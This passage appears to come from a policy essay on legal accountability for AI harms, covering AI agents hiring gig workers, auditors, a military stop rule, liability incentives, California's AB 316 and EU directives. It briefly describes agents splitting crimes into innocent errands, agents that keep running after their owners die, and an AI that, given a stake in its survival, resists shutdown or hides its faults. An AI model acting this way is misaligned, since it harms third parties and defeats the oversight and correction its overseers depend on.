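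Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers crimes in which an AI agent hires people through online job platforms. On one such platform, an agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a Barcelona club. An agent could split a crime into errands that seem equally innocent, so that nobody it hired knew the plan. Krook would hold users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for public harm. The case for strict liability is stronger for users and developers than for workers. Convicting a courier who knows only the address on a parcel would punish the person who is easiest to catch but has little control over the agent's plan.

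### Auditors, and a pause after civilian deaths

A company that investigates itself can choose what to reveal, as xAI did when it blamed an unnamed employee for Grok's posts about South Africa. DeBardeleben proposes that, in AI systems, the process that suggests an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. The principle applies equally well to the companies that run these systems.

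In October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such an expert might have asked in June why an agent with internet access and reduced safeguards was running without a live alarm. Companies will object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or security weaknesses. The experts may also come to share a company's priorities after years inside it. The experts would need the right to report to a regulator without the company's approval.

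Governments that demand openness can also withhold information. Australia published the recommendations of its review but not the findings, so the public still cannot judge how well the government handled the warning.

In war, an inquiry may finish long after the army has used the same system thousands more times. Brian Hudson proposes a remedy in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger three things:

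- a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions;
- an independent review of the data and of how officers approved the strike;
- a public explanation of the system's part in it.

Hudson takes the idea from software companies, some of which stop releasing new features when a service fails more than an agreed amount. The rule would not treat every civilian death as a crime.

After Minab, the rule would have required the US to stop using Maven in similar missions until reviewers had examined the targeting database. They might have found other outdated entries before anyone bombed those sites. The Pentagon instead made Maven a permanent programme in March, while its investigation was still under way. Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so suspending it could have slowed most of the air campaign. That delay is the main military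 objection to the rule, but Maven's wide use also means that one faulty database could affect a large number of strikes.

Suspending the software might not protect civilians. Commanders who kept up the same pace with the same database and less help might make more mistakes. The rule would work better if it also limited the number of strikes to what staff could check by other means. Someone outside the chain of command would have to decide when evidence was credible, because commanders would otherwise have a reason to deny harm or hide their use of AI.

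### When carelessness is cheaper

Reports and audits establish what happened, while liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. That reason is stronger when victims win their lawsuits more often.

Suppose an AI product has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of $1,000,000, and its maker can remove the risk for $6,000. The expected loss is $10,000, so society gains if the maker removes the risk. But a company that cares only about money compares the $6,000 with its own expected liability. If victims can prove fault 40 per cent of the time, that liability is 0.01 × 0.4 × $1,000,000, or $4,000, and the company will leave the risk in place. If victims recover their losses 90 per cent of the time, the liability is $9,000 and the company will pay for the precaution. Removing the risk saves the company money only if victims recover their losses more than 60 per cent of the time.

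The company's wealth matters too. If it has only $500,000 to lose, its expected liability falls to $4,500 even at the 90 per cent recovery rate, and it again does nothing. Compulsory insurance can help if insurers charge more for riskier products. If the precaution cost $12,000, even certain liability would not persuade the company to take it, but victims would at least receive compensation. (All of this treats the loss as a sum of money, which suits a burnt-out factory better than a death.)

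Legislators can improve victims' chances in court by removing defences, helping victims obtain evidence, or dropping the requirement to prove fault. California and the European Union have tried different combinations.

### California's ban on one defence

Under AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026 and codified in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone sued over harm from AI they developed, modified or used cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

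The law is preventive. A legislative analysis, Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with the banned defence. Its one example of an attempt was Air Canada's chatbot case, but it wrongly attributed the tribunal's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. Supporters did not want to wait decades while courts considered such defences. Business groups feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, but the clause on other defences should prevent that.

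That clause also lets companies make much of the argument for a responsibility gap in court. A company can no longer argue that its AI acted alone, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". In the worked example, AB 316 would raise the 40 per cent success rate only if companies would otherwise have won some cases with the banned defence.

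AB 316 does not create a new right to sue. The doctor in the false article could use it to stop the news site from blaming its agents, but she would still have to prove defamation and negligence.

AB 316 is even less useful to victims of war. After the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, families of the people killed sued the US government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected their claims, holding that federal law protected the government from claims over wartime combat and that the companies could not be liable either. A state law like AB 316 cannot remove that protection.

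### Europe's surviving directive and the one it dropped

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than AB 316 for people injured by AI products. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

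The directive also helps victims with evidence. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove fully, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the evidence makes likely. The company can try to disprove these presumptions. In the worked example, such rules could move a company from the 40 per cent case towards the 90 per cent case, although nobody yet knows how far.

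Matthias argued that manufacturers cannot control machines that keep learning. The directive requires courts to take a product's ability to learn into account, and its preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This determines who pays for the harm, but not who deserves blame. Manufacturers are also not liable for every error. A cancer test that gives occasional false alarms, for example, may still be as safe as patients are entitled to expect. Companies can usually escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though national governments may remove this defence.

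The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover damage to reputation, so the doctor would have to rely on national defamation law. Only individuals can claim under it, which would exclude the German publishers that sued Google. It also offers little to the family of someone killed in an air strike, because a targeting program can work as designed and still help an army kill civilians. The family would in any case have trouble suing over another state's military action.

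A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped with some of these harms. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including claims by companies and claims against businesses that merely used an AI system. It would have covered any damage that national law compensates, which could include discrimination or damage to reputation. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output.

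The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups and some governments thought the proposal duplicated the AI Act and the revised product rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, said dropping it would benefit big technology companies. The complaint about duplication was reasonable for physical injuries but weaker for harms that the product rules exclude. Victims of those harms still depend on national law, often without special help in obtaining evidence from inside an AI company.

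### An AI system that can be sued

Some legal theorists would let victims sue the AI system itself. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim may have nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues propose giving such agents a limited form of legal personhood, with duties and property but not all human rights. A court could then seize the agent's money or order its software shut down.

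One proposal is modeled on maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can have the ship arrested and sold to pay the victim, without assuming that the ship is conscious. Similarly, it could be easier to recover damages from an AI agent with its own funds than from a worldwide group of programmers who each contributed a little code.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, dispute this reading of maritime law. They point out that American courts have also heard cases named after 422 casks of wine and a batch of "Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness", without holding the wine or the powders responsible. Such cases give a court power over an object so that its ruling binds everyone with an interest in that object, including absent or unknown owners. On this account, a court could seize an agent's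 money without making the agent a legal person. They do not reject personhood altogether, because they think that treating some more advanced future systems as mere objects could make the law incoherent.

The more serious objection is that personhood could shield the people who profit from AI from liability. Suppose the company in the worked example could transfer its product to an AI "person" that owned only $100,000, and victims could not legally claim from anyone else. At a 90 per cent recovery rate, the expected liability would fall from $9,000 to $900, and nobody would spend $6,000 on the precaution. The Senate analysis of AB 316 quotes a similar warning by the legal scholar Michael Duffy. Companies can already limit their losses through subsidiaries, but courts sometimes hold the owners liable.

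Suing the AI system would not deter it either because, as DeBardeleben points out, it has no career to lose. Developers might try to give it a stake in its own survival, but it could then resist being shut down or hide its faults.

A compensation fund can pay victims without treating software as a person. Every company that deploys agents could pay into it, and it could cover harms whose source nobody can identify. But if all companies pay the same amount, a company gains nothing by being careful, so contributions should rise with a company's record of harm. The fund should also be able to recover its money from an operator who is identified later. For an agent designed to keep running after its owner is gone, the law could require whoever launches it to buy insurance first and to name a person or company that can shut it down.
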